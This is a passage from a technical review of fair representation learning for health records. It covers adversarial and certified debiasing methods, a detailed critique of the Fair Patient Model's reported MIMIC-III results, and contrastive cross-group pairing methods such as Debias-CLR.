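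Demographic parity is therefore the guarantee that covers every future task. A hospital may want equal flag rates across groups for an underdiagnosed condition but not for deaths, and the same representation cannot have distributions that match across groups for one task and differ for the other. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes often differ between groups, and they leave open how to build a fairness framework that forces neither equality nor quotas.

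### Prototypes and autoencoders

The method in *Learning Fair Representations* describes each person by their similarity to $K$ prototypes, which are points $v_k$ in the same space as the original data. Person $n$, with data $x_n$, belongs to prototype $k$ with probability

$$M_{nk} = \frac{e^{-d(x_n, v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x_n, v_j)}}$$

where $d$ is a distance with adjustable weights for each feature. Training moves the prototypes to minimise

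$$L = A_z \sum_k \left|\bar{M}_k^A - \bar{M}_k^B\right| + A_x \sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2 + A_y L_y$$

The first term compares the groups' average membership in each prototype. The second is the error in reconstructing each person's data from the prototypes, and the third, $L_y$, is the error in predicting an outcome. The constants $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$ weight the three terms.

Zemel and colleagues also ran a first test of whether the representation could be reused for a different prediction, using US census data. They trained it with sex as the sensitive attribute and income as the outcome, then used it to predict age. Compared with a linear model on the original data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap shrank by more than 97%.

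Matching averages protects only against classifiers that are linear in the memberships. Suppose half of group A has a membership of 1 in some prototype and the other half has 0, while everyone in group B has 0.5. The averages are equal, so the first term is zero. But a rule that flags memberships above 0.9 selects half of group A and nobody in group B. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues identified this weakness in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) and proposed a method that compares whole distributions.

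They started from a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution and draws the vector from it. Both encoder and decoder receive the sensitive attribute $s$ as an extra input, so the vector does not need to carry it for the decoder to rebuild the record. Leaving out the parts that use outcome labels, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid h, s)\right] - KL\left(q(h \mid x, s)\,\Vert\,p(h)\right) - \beta \left\lVert \overline{\psi(h)}_A - \overline{\psi(h)}_B \right\rVert^2$$

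The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pulls every patient's distribution $q$ towards the same bell-shaped distribution $p(h)$, regardless of group. The third, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the group averages of many functions $\psi$ of the vector. If the square were one of these functions, the comparison would reveal the leak above, because the average squared membership is 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

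Louizos and colleagues warn that when an attribute is correlated with the outcome, removing it without regard to the outcome can ruin the representation, because much of the information that predicts the outcome is removed too. They addressed this by including outcome labels in training, which loses some of the task independence that makes the approach attractive.

Both teams tested their methods on the Heritage Health data, a set of insurance claims released for a prediction contest. The task was to predict whether each of 147,473 patients would spend any time in hospital in a year, with age as the sensitive attribute. Only 15% did, and Louizos and colleagues report that every classifier in their comparison seemed to predict "no" for everyone. Such a classifier is 85% accurate and satisfies demographic parity perfectly, so the test is a poor measure of whether the vectors were useful. Checking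 whether age could be predicted from the vectors was more informative. With either team's method, a linear classifier did no better than chance, but a random forest, which can find non-linear patterns, did better.

### Training against an adversary

Madras and colleagues make the search for such patterns part of training. Their method is a form of adversarial debiasing, which trains a representation so that a second model, the adversary, cannot predict the sensitive attribute from it. It uses four neural networks. An encoder $E$ computes the vector $h$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the record from $h$ and the group, a classifier $c$ predicts an outcome, and the adversary $q$ guesses the group. The objective is

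$$\min_{E,\,D,\,c}\;\max_{q}\;\; \alpha L_{class} + \beta L_{rec} + \gamma L_{adv}$$

where $L_{class}$ is the classifier's error, $L_{rec}$ is the reconstruction error, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set their relative importance. For demographic parity, with the groups numbered 0 and 1 and $n_g$ patients in group $g$, the adversary's score is

$$L_{adv} = 1 - \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \left|q(h_i) - g\right|$$

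A perfect adversary scores 1, and one that gives the same answer for everyone scores 0. When every guess is 0 or 1, the score is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the best possible adversary's score equals the limit on the parity gap.

Averaging within each group matters when one group is small. Suppose there are 950 majority patients and 50 minority patients, and one entry of the vector is 1 for 30 of the majority (3.2%) and 20 of the minority (40%). An adversary trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, would give a patient with a 1 a 40% chance of belonging to the minority. Since this is below 50%, it would classify every patient as majority, and its classifications would not reveal the difference between the groups. Under the score above, flagging the patients with a 1 gives 0.368, the full difference between the two rates.

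Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Take a batch of 64 patients and compute their vectors.
2. Keep the adversary fixed, and adjust the encoder, decoder and classifier to lower the whole objective.
3. Keep those three fixed, and adjust the adversary to raise $L_{adv}$.
4. Repeat, in the published experiments for 1,000 passes through the data.
5. Discard everything except the encoder, and freeze it.

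For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the outcome label, and the score averages its errors within each combination of group and outcome.

In the experiments, the encoder received the sensitive attribute along with the record. A hospital that copied this design would need demographic data for every new patient as well as for the training set. Developers of models for downstream tasks could work without that data.

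### The transfer experiment on insurance claims

Madras and colleagues then tested whether fairness carries over to new tasks, using records of more than 60,000 patients from the Heritage Health data. The sensitive attribute was age, split at 70. They trained the encoder with the equalized-odds adversary, using labels derived from the Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death from a patient's set of coexisting illnesses. They turned the classifier off ($\alpha = 0$) because this worked better, and kept the decoder so that the adversary would not remove information that later tasks might need.

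They froze the encoder and trained a small network on its vectors for each of ten new tasks, with no fairness term. Each task was to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular group of conditions that year. They measured fairness as the sum of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates, which can range from 0 to 2.

| Source of the input | Average gap over ten tasks | Tasks with the smallest gap | Accuracy of predicting age group from the vector |
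|---|---|---|---|
| Original records, no representation | 0.261 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary network trained on the Charlson index | 0.244 | 1 | 78.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for unfair predictions | 0.232 | 1 | 78.4% |
| Adversary that sees only the predictions | 0.249 | 1 | 78.6–78.7% |
| Adversary that sees the vector | 0.158 | 7 | 76.1% |

The average gap was about 39% smaller than with the original records, although the paper's text reports an improvement of about 20%. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with the other representations. The third and fourth rows are perhaps the best evidence for the approach. Both methods corrected the Charlson predictions, which made those predictions fairer but did little for the new tasks. Correcting the vector helped with most of them.

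Still, gaps remained. For metabolic conditions, the gap was 0.439, compared with 0.510 with the original records. The theorem did not guarantee an improvement, because the adversary used Charlson labels, while the new tasks had different outcomes. The age predictions are hard to interpret because always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time, and plain accuracy can miss a leak that affects the smaller group. Age is also an unusual test of fairness in medicine because many disease rates change with age.

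### Guarantees that developers can compute

The theorem requires the best possible adversary, but training produces only a fairly good one. If the adversary is weak, its low score makes the representation look fairer than it is. Jovanović and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only a limited number of different vectors. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts patients into leaves and gives everyone in a leaf the same vector. Each split tries to separate patients by outcome while keeping the mix of groups in each leaf even. They can then count the groups in each leaf on held-out data, calculate an upper confidence limit for the best adversary's balanced accuracy, and convert it into a limit on the parity gap. This limit holds with 95% confidence for any classifier trained on the vectors.

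On the Heritage Health data, again with age as the sensitive attribute, one such representation gave 79.3% accuracy and a measured parity gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1. The researchers trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. Some had larger gaps than the original classifier, so testing that one alone would have understated the risk. However, a guarantee that allows a gap of up to 39.1 points offers a hospital little reassurance.

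The certificates were often looser on new tasks. For all five conditions not used in training, the trees could reduce the measured gap to 5 points or less, while some competing methods could not. The certified limits for those representations ranged from 12 to 57 points. For arthritis and spine conditions, the version with a limit of 12 points was 69.5% accurate. Allowing a measured gap of up to 20 points raised accuracy to 74.4%, but also raised the certified limit to 55 points. A competing method without a certificate reached 78.3% accuracy within the same 20-point gap.

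Luo and colleagues let the user choose the limit on the parity gap. They set aside part of the training data, train a representation on the rest, and train a separate adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from it. They then use the adversary's predictions on the reserved patients to calculate an upper confidence bound on the gap. If the bound is above the user's limit, the method returns no representation. It does not test another candidate on the same patients, because with repeated attempts one would eventually pass by chance.

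They tested this on 55,000 Heritage Health patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The limits ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. They trained 20 representations with each method, each on a different random sample. The new method kept within the limits in at least 90% of runs, even when the downstream task was to predict sex. The 2018 method of Madras and colleagues consistently exceeded the limits on that task, and it exceeded them more often when the task changed from predicting the Charlson index to predicting age. Twenty runs are a small sample for checking a 10% failure rate, since a method that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

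The new guarantee still assumes that the separate adversary is close to the best possible. Luo and colleagues used census data to test a version without this assumption, but its limit was so conservative that the vectors lost much of their predictive value. Both versions assume that future patients resemble those in the training data.

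## The Fair Patient Model and what its results show

The Fair Patient Model, which Sivarajkumar and colleagues published in 2023, changes pre-training much less than the adversarial and certified methods do. It keeps the stacked denoising autoencoder of Deep Patient and gives patients from the smaller group more weight in the reconstruction loss, with no adversary and no guarantee. The paper reports enough counts and error figures for readers to check many of its claims.

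### Patients, inputs and tasks

The cohort consists of 35,351 adults in MIMIC-III (15,350 women and 20,001 men) who had at least one clinical note from their first admission. They stayed in hospital for 10.3 days on average, and 11.5% died in hospital. Each patient has 16,965 features, of which 100 are topic weights from the notes and the rest come from structured data such as diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests and billing codes. Before extracting topics, the researchers removed negated phrases so that "no history of diabetes" would not count as a mention of diabetes. Three layers of 500 units turn each patient's features into a vector of 500 numbers.

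The four downstream tasks are to predict death within 30 days, 60 days, 90 days and one year.

| Death within | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,552 (16.6%) | 3,088 (15.4%) |
| 60 days | 2,963 (19.3%) | 3,597 (18.0%) |
| 90 days | 3,242 (21.1%) | 3,981 (19.9%) |
| 1 year | 4,585 (29.9%) | 5,613 (28.1%) |

Sivarajkumar and colleagues call the difference between the sexes a bias in the data. But the rates are unadjusted, and the women may have been older or sicker on arrival.

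The predictions came from XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It beat random forests and single decision trees. Logistic regression, which is a linear probe when the vectors are frozen, performed poorly, so any information the vectors hold about the risk of death is hard to extract with a linear rule.

### The weighted reconstruction loss

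The model minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \lVert x_i - x'_i \rVert^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{freq}(c_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is patient $i$'s record, $x'_i$ is its reconstruction and $c_i$ is the patient's group, here their sex. If the frequency is a share of the cohort, each woman has a weight of $1/0.434 = 2.30$ and each man $1/0.566 = 1.77$. A woman therefore counts about 1.3 times as much as a man.

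Let $E_F$ and $E_M$ be the average squared errors for women and men. Without weights, the loss is $0.434E_F + 0.566E_M$. Weighting cancels the group sizes, so the loss becomes $E_F + E_M$.

This is a mild correction. Suppose an adjustment to the network raises the women's average error by 1 unit and lowers the men's by $a$ units. The adjustment lowers the plain loss if $a$ is above 0.77, and the weighted loss if $a$ is above 1. It lowers one loss and raises the other only when $a$ is between those values. The weights would matter far more for a small group. If a group made up 7.6% of patients, as Medicaid patients do among intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, each member would count about 12 times as much as a patient outside the group.

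Even a large weight would not make the vectors independent of sex, which the demographic parity guarantee requires. A network that rebuilt every record perfectly would have zero loss under any weights, and a classifier could still recover each patient's sex from the vectors. Minimizing the loss may even favor keeping that information, because the inputs include demographic data, apparently including sex. For a column of zeros and ones, the error from always outputting the average is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of ones. This error is highest, at 0.25, when the column is evenly split. For sex in this cohort it is 0.246, and giving the two sexes equal total weight raises it to 0.25. The researchers did not report how well a classifier could predict sex from the vectors.

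The weighting also does not guarantee that the network reconstructs both groups equally well. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) showed that ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), the linear counterpart of an autoencoder, can favour one of two equally large groups. Suppose PCA can keep only one number per patient. In group A, only the first of two measurements varies, with a variance of 4. In group B, only the second varies, with a variance of 1. Dropping the second measurement adds less error than dropping the first, so PCA reconstructs group A perfectly and loses everything that distinguishes the patients in group B. Inverse-frequency weights do not change this result because the groups are the same size.

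Different weights could still help. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) measures each group's regret, which is how much its error exceeds the lowest error possible if the compression were fitted to that group alone. The method balances total error against the regret of the worst-served group. Under a technical condition on the data, the best solution is ordinary PCA with adjusted group weights. However, those weights depend on how hard each group is to compress alongside the others, which a head count does not measure.

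### Results against two comparison models

Sivarajkumar and colleagues compared their model with a plain stacked autoencoder and with one trained on data reweighted by the Kamiran–Calders method. This method, which Ionescu and colleagues also examined, weights patients by group and outcome. For death within 30 days, the cohort's counts give weights of 0.96 for women who died, 1.03 for men who died, 1.01 for women who survived and 0.99 for men who survived. Because the weights depend on the outcome, each task needs its own weighted data set and its own autoencoder, which loses the advantage of using one representation for many tasks.

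In the table below, the parity ratio is the share of men flagged divided by the share of women flagged, and its ideal value is 1. The opportunity gap is the difference between the sexes in the rate of missed deaths, and its ideal value is 0. The ideal value of the third fairness measure is 1.

| Task | Model | Parity ratio | Opportunity gap | Equalized odds ratio | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
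| 30 days | Plain autoencoder | 0.170 | 0.030 | 0.137 | 0.838 | 0.651 |
| | Fair Patient Model | 1.164 | 0.042 | 1.279 | 0.838 | 0.649 |
| | Reweighted data | 3.053 | 0.087 | 3.829 | 0.836 | 0.647 |
| 60 days | Plain autoencoder | 0.556 | 0.246 | 0.200 | 0.813 | 0.618 |
| | Fair Patient Model | 1.081 | 0.009 | 1.079 | 0.813 | 0.658 |
| | Reweighted data | 1.132 | 0.045 | 1.424 | 0.808 | 0.645 |
| 90 days | Plain autoencoder | 0.657 | 0.147 | 0.506 | 0.795 | 0.653 |
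| | Fair Patient Model | 1.145 | 0.047 | 1.270 | 0.795 | 0.668 |
| | Reweighted data | 1.948 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.791 | 0.611 |
| 1 year | Plain autoencoder | 1.020 | 0.103 | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.677 |
| | Fair Patient Model | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0.829 | 0.719 | 0.690 |
| | Reweighted data | 1.495 | 0.015 | 1.585 | 0.695 | 0.609 |

The Fair Patient Model is closer to the ideal value than the plain autoencoder on 10 of the 12 fairness figures, all except the opportunity gap at 30 days and the parity ratio at one year. The researchers still conclude that their model was fairer on all the tasks. They present its larger 30-day opportunity gap as an improvement, although by their own definition a gap of zero is best.

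The paper also states that reweighting did worse than the plain autoencoder on every task, but at 60 days reweighting did better on all three fairness measures. Reweighting's 90-day equalized odds ratio is probably a misprint, since it matches the opportunity gap beside it to four decimal places.

### How far the fairness figures can be trusted

The Kamiran–Calders weights are unlikely to have caused these differences. They stay between 0.96 and 1.03 across all four tasks, so the reweighted autoencoder trained on almost the same data as the plain one, with the same settings. Yet the 30-day parity ratio went from 0.17, meaning the model flagged women almost six times as often as men, to 3.05, meaning it flagged men three times as often as women. Random variation between training runs is a more plausible cause, and it could equally explain the Fair Patient Model's better figures.

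The plain autoencoder's results vary in a similar way. Its opportunity gap is 0.030 for one of the two mortality tasks and 0.246 for the other, although the tasks are nearly the same. Its pre-training uses no outcome labels, so the same vectors can serve every task, and 86% of the patients who died within 60 days had died within 30.

Ratios become this unstable when a classifier flags very few people, and the 30-day figures suggest that this one did. If the test patients died at the cohort's rates and the researchers report the opportunity gap without its sign, the plain autoencoder's accuracy and three fairness figures fit a classifier that flags about 4% of the women who die and 1% of the men who die. It would flag about 1% of all patients, although 16% die. In a test set of 7,000 people, a fifth of the cohort, it would flag roughly 56 women and 12 men. Flagging ten more men would raise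 the parity ratio from 0.17 to 0.31.

Sivarajkumar and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not report repeated training runs. A test set of that size would contain about 510 women and 620 men who died within 30 days. If a model correctly identified 10% of each group, the opportunity gap would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The 30-day gaps of 3.0 and 4.2 points are therefore too close to tell apart, so this exception is weak evidence against the model, and many of the other figures are equally weak evidence in its favor. The plain autoencoder's 60-day gap of 24.6 points is too large to come from the choice of test patients alone, but it could still come from one unlucky training run.

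The equalized odds ratio has a further problem. The formula in the paper multiplies two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{FPR}_{\text{men}}}{\text{FPR}_{\text{women}}} \times \frac{\text{FNR}_{\text{men}}}{\text{FNR}_{\text{women}}}$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR the rate of missed deaths. Suppose a model gives false alarms to 10% of surviving men and 5% of surviving women, and misses 40% of the men who die and 80% of the women. The product is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, a perfect score for a model that is plainly worse at finding women who are about to die. Such cancellation is easy to produce, because a lower cut-off for one sex increases its false alarms and reduces its missed deaths. Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, instead takes the smaller of the true-positive and false-positive rate ratios, as Yu and colleagues do. In this example the result is 0.33.

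When a classifier flags few people, it misses nearly all the deaths in both groups, so the second ratio is close to 1. The product is then close to the false-positive ratio, which rises and falls with the parity ratio. The product and the parity ratio do move together in many rows of the results table, so the 12 fairness figures are not 12 separate pieces of evidence.

Parity is also a doubtful target for predicting death, since women in this cohort died slightly more often than men. A perfect classifier would therefore have a parity ratio of 0.93 or 0.94 on each task. At 30, 60 and 90 days, the Fair Patient Model flagged men more often than women, even though women died more often. At one year, its ratio of 0.966 is closer to the true ratio than the plain autoencoder's 1.020, although it is further from 1.

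A model can reach a parity ratio near 1 without a special loss. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) trained a model to predict hospital deaths in MIMIC-III without any fairness correction. The model's parity ratio between the sexes was 1.18, within the study's acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2. The Fair Patient Model's ratio at 30 days was about the same, at 1.16, and the plain autoencoder's 0.17 looks like the unusual result. The comparison is loose because the tasks were somewhat different.

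The two autoencoders differed in their training settings as well as their loss. In the paper, the plain one used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 patients, while the Fair Patient Model used a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32. Even a reliable difference between them could come from those settings. It would be better to train both versions many times with the same settings, changing only the loss weights.

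### Accuracy close to predicting survival for everyone

The Fair Patient Model, which the researchers report achieved fairness without losing accuracy, was about as accurate as predicting that every patient would survive. Most patients survive, so that prediction would be right for 84.0% of the cohort at 30 days, 81.4% at 60, 79.6% at 90 and 71.2% at one year. The model scored 83.8%, 81.3%, 79.5% and 71.9%. Its average accuracy, reported in the abstract, was 0.7912, compared with 0.7905 for always predicting survival.

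This comparison uses death rates from the whole cohort, and the rates among test patients may have been slightly different. If the rates were the same, the model raised more false alarms than correct flags in the first three results. At one year, correct flags outnumbered false alarms by only about 7 per 1,000 patients.

AUROC does not depend on a cut-off and is more informative. The Fair Patient Model's AUROC ranges from 0.649 to 0.690, so its vectors carry only a little information about the risk of death. Its AUROC is 0.013 to 0.040 higher than the plain autoencoder's on three of the four tasks. At 30 days it is 0.002 lower, a difference well within sampling error.

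These values are surprisingly low for the data available. The researchers write that they took structured data from each patient's last encounter, and coders assign diagnosis codes after a stay ends. For patients who died in hospital, the inputs may therefore contain information that nobody had when a prediction would have been useful, which should have made the task easier. It is also hard to judge from a model this weak how much accuracy is lost by making it fairer. If a representation has already lost most of the information about who will die, a fairness correction can reduce accuracy only a little further.

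### What reconstruction error says about features

Sivarajkumar and colleagues compared reconstruction errors to support their claim that the vectors preserve clinical information well. The overall loss was 2.476 × 10⁻⁶ for the Fair Patient Model and 2.482 × 10⁻⁶ for the plain autoencoder. This 0.25% difference may mean nothing, because the first loss is a weighted average and the second is not.

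The training losses differ far more, at 2.476 millionths for the Fair Patient Model and 437.2 millionths for the plain autoencoder. The researchers take this as a sign that the plain autoencoder was overfitting, or memorising its training patients. But overfitting normally makes the loss on new patients higher than the training loss, and the plain autoencoder's validation loss was slightly lower, at 436.9 millionths. A difference in how the two programs scaled their losses could explain the gap between the models.

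The researchers also list the ten features that each model reconstructed best. The Fair Patient Model's errors on its ten run from 63 to 71 millionths, and the plain autoencoder's from 32 to 36, about half as large. The lists share no features, so they do not allow a direct comparison. The researchers nonetheless write that their model did better on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and hyponatremia (low blood sodium). Both appear only in the plain autoencoder's list, with errors of about 36 millionths. If the lists contain the ten smallest errors, the Fair Patient Model's errors on these two conditions were at least 71 millionths.

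The lists of worst features are easier to compare because seven features clearly appear in both. The Fair Patient Model had the lower error on five of them, but only one difference is more than 2%. That feature is a billing code for follow-up hospital care, and the errors were 0.142 and 0.174. Neither set of lists is consistent with the overall losses, which are supposed to be averages over all features. An average cannot be smaller than every number in it, yet both overall losses are more than ten times smaller than the smallest error listed for the same model.

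Low error on a rare feature can be meaningless. If two of 35,351 patients have a diagnosis, a decoder that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 57 millionths, in the same range as the "best" features. Some of those features, such as spinal sepsis and an aneurysm behind the left knee, may well be that rare. Others, such as pneumonia and coronary artery disease, are common illnesses, although each column may record only one wording of the diagnosis.

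Training with squared error also favors keeping whatever varies most, which may have little to do with patients' health. If a billing code appears for 25% of patients, a network that always outputs the average has an error of 0.1875 for that code. For a disease that 0.5% of patients have, the error is 0.005, about 38 times smaller. Because space in the vector is limited, the network reduces its error more by keeping the billing code than the disease, even if the disease doubles the risk of death.

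Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured a similar effect in photographs. They trained one classifier on the image patterns that explain the most variation between pixels and another on those that explain the least. The first was 45% accurate with 90% of the variation, and the second was 55% accurate with only 20%. In another experiment, autoencoders with the same reconstruction error led to classification accuracies from 50% to almost 90%. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification was small for images without backgrounds, so it depends on the data and may differ for hospital records.

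The type of damage to the input matters too. Balestriero and LeCun proved that masking, or hiding parts of an input, can make the learned features more useful, but that adding Gaussian noise, small random amounts drawn from a bell curve, does not. Sivarajkumar and colleagues describe masking when they introduce the plain autoencoder, but their formula for the Fair Patient Model adds Gaussian noise at a level of 5%. With masking, the network has to infer a missing diabetes code from the metformin prescription, whereas slight noise on every entry leaves the code visible, so training does less to teach the network that connection.

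Medical imaging is a closer parallel because researchers there have tested whether fairer reconstruction leads to fairer diagnosis. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) degraded chest X-rays and brain scans, restored them with neural networks, and passed the results to diagnostic models. As they added noise to the brain scans, the standard measure of image quality fell by 26%, but the models' accuracy in outlining tumours changed by at most about 3%. For the X-rays, image quality fell by 9% and average AUROC changed by about 1%.

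Fairness did not closely track image quality either. Across 36 combinations of chest finding and restoration method, the gap between the sexes grew significantly in eight and shrank significantly in none. Wohlrapp and colleagues then retrained the restoration networks so that every combination of age group, sex and race appeared equally often, which is close to what the Fair Patient Model's weights do. They also tried penalizing unequal errors in the final diagnosis. Both methods had limited effect. These results give little support to the Fair Patient Model's assumption that balancing reconstruction between groups will balance the predictions, although the experiment restored images rather than compressing records and kept the diagnostic models fixed.

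### Which model the results describe

The paper describes its method inconsistently, and the differences could affect the results. Most seriously, the appendix states that the model also penalises differences between the groups' vector distributions, but it gives no formula for this penalty, and the main text does not mention it. Such a penalty would push the vectors towards independence from sex, as in the variational fair autoencoder. If the researchers used it, the results do not show what weighting achieves alone. The appendix also describes weighting input features, whereas the formula in the main text weights patients.

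The size of the input is also unclear. The main text describes 16,965 columns, but the appendix lists an input layer of 100 units, which is the number of note topics. With 100 inputs and 500 units in each layer, the network would expand the record instead of compressing it, and could nearly copy its input without learning how diagnoses and treatments relate. The lists of reconstructed features include billing codes and diagnoses, so the model that produced them must have received more than the topics as input.

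The paper's description of scaling also conflicts with the network's output range. The researchers rescaled continuous measurements to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the last layer can output only values between 0 and 1 according to the main text, or between −1 and 1 according to the appendix. Neither range allows the network to reproduce a laboratory result two standard deviations above the mean, and such abnormal results often matter most. Even with the wider range, the average error for a normally distributed test would be at least 0.15. That would place the test among the ten worst features, but none of those is a laboratory test. The network's inputs, or their scaling, therefore probably differed from what the paper describes.

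There are smaller discrepancies too:

- The abstract gives 34,739 patients, 612 fewer than the cohort in the main text.
- The structured data come from each patient's last encounter in one passage and are averages over all encounters in another.
- A table of XGBoost accuracies for the Fair Patient Model contains the plain autoencoder's figures from the main results.
- One passage describes more patients as dead than alive, the opposite of the counts by sex.

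Some of these may be drafting errors in the preprint. Sivarajkumar and colleagues still report 34,739 patients and an average accuracy of 0.7912 in the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* in December 2023.

### An independent comparison

Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the Fair Patient Model as a comparison for their own method in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*. They tested it on 33,721 MIMIC-III patients, using data from the first 24 hours in intensive care, and averaged the results over five runs. They judged fairness by age, ethnicity and insurance instead of sex. Their equalized-odds measure averages the differences between subgroups in true-positive and false-positive rates, so lower values are better.

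| Task | Fair Patient Model: AUROC | Gap | Model without demographic inputs: AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.93 | 14.1% | 0.90 | 5.8% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.96 | 11.1% | 0.98 | 2.8% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.83 | 13.5% | 0.78 | 2.6% |

The Fair Patient Model had a much larger gap on every task than a model that left out demographic data. An adversarially debiased model also had smaller gaps than the Fair Patient Model on the first two tasks, though not on ventilation. The AUROC of 0.93 for death is far above the 0.65 to 0.69 in the original paper, but the inputs and outcome differed. A score of 0.96 for predicting a long stay from one day of data is suspiciously high, so some inputs may have revealed the outcome.

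The comparison by Hooman and colleagues is not a replication of the original result. Its description mentions a weighted reconstruction loss but not which groups determined the weights. If they weighted by sex, as in the original, there was no reason to expect smaller gaps by age, ethnicity or insurance. They also did not include the same autoencoder without weights, so their figures cannot show how the weighting affected the gaps, if at all.

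## Contrastive and multimodal methods for reducing bias in patient representations

The Fair Patient Model changes how much each patient counts in training. Contrastive learning instead lets developers choose which records the network should treat as alike. Pairing similar patients from different demographic groups can train the network to ignore group membership.

A contrastive method is fair pre-training in the strict sense only if it applies its fairness term before training the network on outcome labels. If it applies the term while training the network to predict readmission, for example, the readmission model may be fairer, but there is less reason to expect its patient representations to be fair for other tasks.

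### How contrastive learning works

Ordinary contrastive learning needs no outcome labels. A common approach for health records, according to *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI*, is to make altered copies of each patient's record, for example by hiding entries or cutting out a stretch of time. Two copies of one record form a positive pair, and other patients' records are negatives. Training pulls the vectors of a positive pair together and pushes the negatives away. The loss for patient $i$ is

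$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(z_i, z_k^-)/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the patient's vector, $z_i^+$ is its positive partner and the $z_k^-$ are the negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

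Suppose Anna and Ben both have heart failure, and the encoder represents each patient with two numbers. The first is 1 for heart failure and −1 for a hip fracture, and the second is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Anna's vector is $(1, 1)$ and Ben's is $(1, -1)$. Both copies of Anna's record give the same vector, so their similarity is 1, and her similarity to Ben is 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, Anna's loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.13$. If the encoder sets the second number to zero, Anna's and Ben's vectors become identical and the loss rises to $\log 2 = 0.69$. Ordinary contrastive learning minimizes this loss, so it trains the encoder to record sex, which helps distinguish these two patients.

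### Pairing similar patients across groups

Suppose instead that Anna's positive partner is Ben and the negative is Clara, a woman with a hip fracture. If the encoder records sex, Anna's similarity to both is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If it drops sex, her similarity is 1 to Ben and −1 to Clara, and the loss falls to $\log(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.02$. With these pairs, the same formula favors an encoder that ignores sex.

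Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025), in *FairContrast*, analyse this effect for general tables of data. They pair each person from the privileged group who had a favourable outcome with someone from the other group who also had it. Everyone else gets a partner with the same outcome and the same group. Under their assumptions, the information that the two vectors of a pair share is

$$I(Z;Y) + (1-\pi)\,I(Z;S \mid Y)$$

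where $I(Z;Y)$ is what the vector reveals about the outcome, $I(Z;S \mid Y)$ is what it reveals about group membership beyond that, and $\pi$ is the share of pairs that cross groups. Contrastive training tends to increase this shared information. Raising $\pi$ from 0 to 0.8 cuts the reward for group information from 1 to 0.2, without any adversary. However, choosing these pairs requires outcome labels, so FairContrast is not fair pre-training in the strict sense.

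The choice of negatives can also cause harm. Most contrastive methods treat every other patient in a batch as a negative, including those with the same illness. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes how this can push similar cases apart in models that match medical images with text, especially when a shortened report leaves out what the cases have in common. Minority patients are more likely to have such reports. In gene-expression research, *Fairness-aware supervised hierarchical contrastive semantic learning for sexual dimorphism analysis* criticises treating men and women with the same disease as negatives.

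### Counterfactual patients without outcome labels

*Debias-CLR* (Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applied cross-group pairing to 2,429 hospital stays by 1,200 heart-failure patients in Chicago. It represented each stay as 2,136 numbers. Clinical BERT, a language model trained on medical text, produced 768 from the diagnoses and 768 from the procedure reports. An LSTM autoencoder, a neural network designed for time series, produced 100 for each of six vital signs.

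The team then constructed a counterfactual partner for each stay. For sex, the procedure was:

1. Rank the 2,136 numbers by how much they reveal about the patient's sex, and mark the top half as sensitive.
2. Calculate the average of each sensitive number among women and among men.
3. Copy each woman's vector, but replace her sensitive numbers with the men's averages. Do the reverse for each man.
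4. Use the copy as the positive partner and all other samples as negatives, and train an encoder with the contrastive loss.

They trained a separate encoder in the same way for Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients. Neither encoder used outcome labels, so Debias-CLR is fair pre-training in the strict sense, although it needs demographic labels.

The counterfactuals are crude because every woman's copy contains the same 1,068 averages. A patient and her copy share only the other half of their numbers, so the loss rewards the encoder for relying on that half. The encoder may discard clinical differences among women along with the differences between women and men.

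To measure bias, the team adapted a test for word embeddings called SC-WEAT. It compares how close each group's vectors are to 12 clinical phenotypes, such as chronic heart disease:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean similarity in group 1} - \text{mean similarity in group 2}}{\text{standard deviation of all similarities}}$$

A value of 0 means that the phenotypes are equally close to both groups on average, and the possible range is −2 to 2.

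| Attribute | Source of phenotypes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
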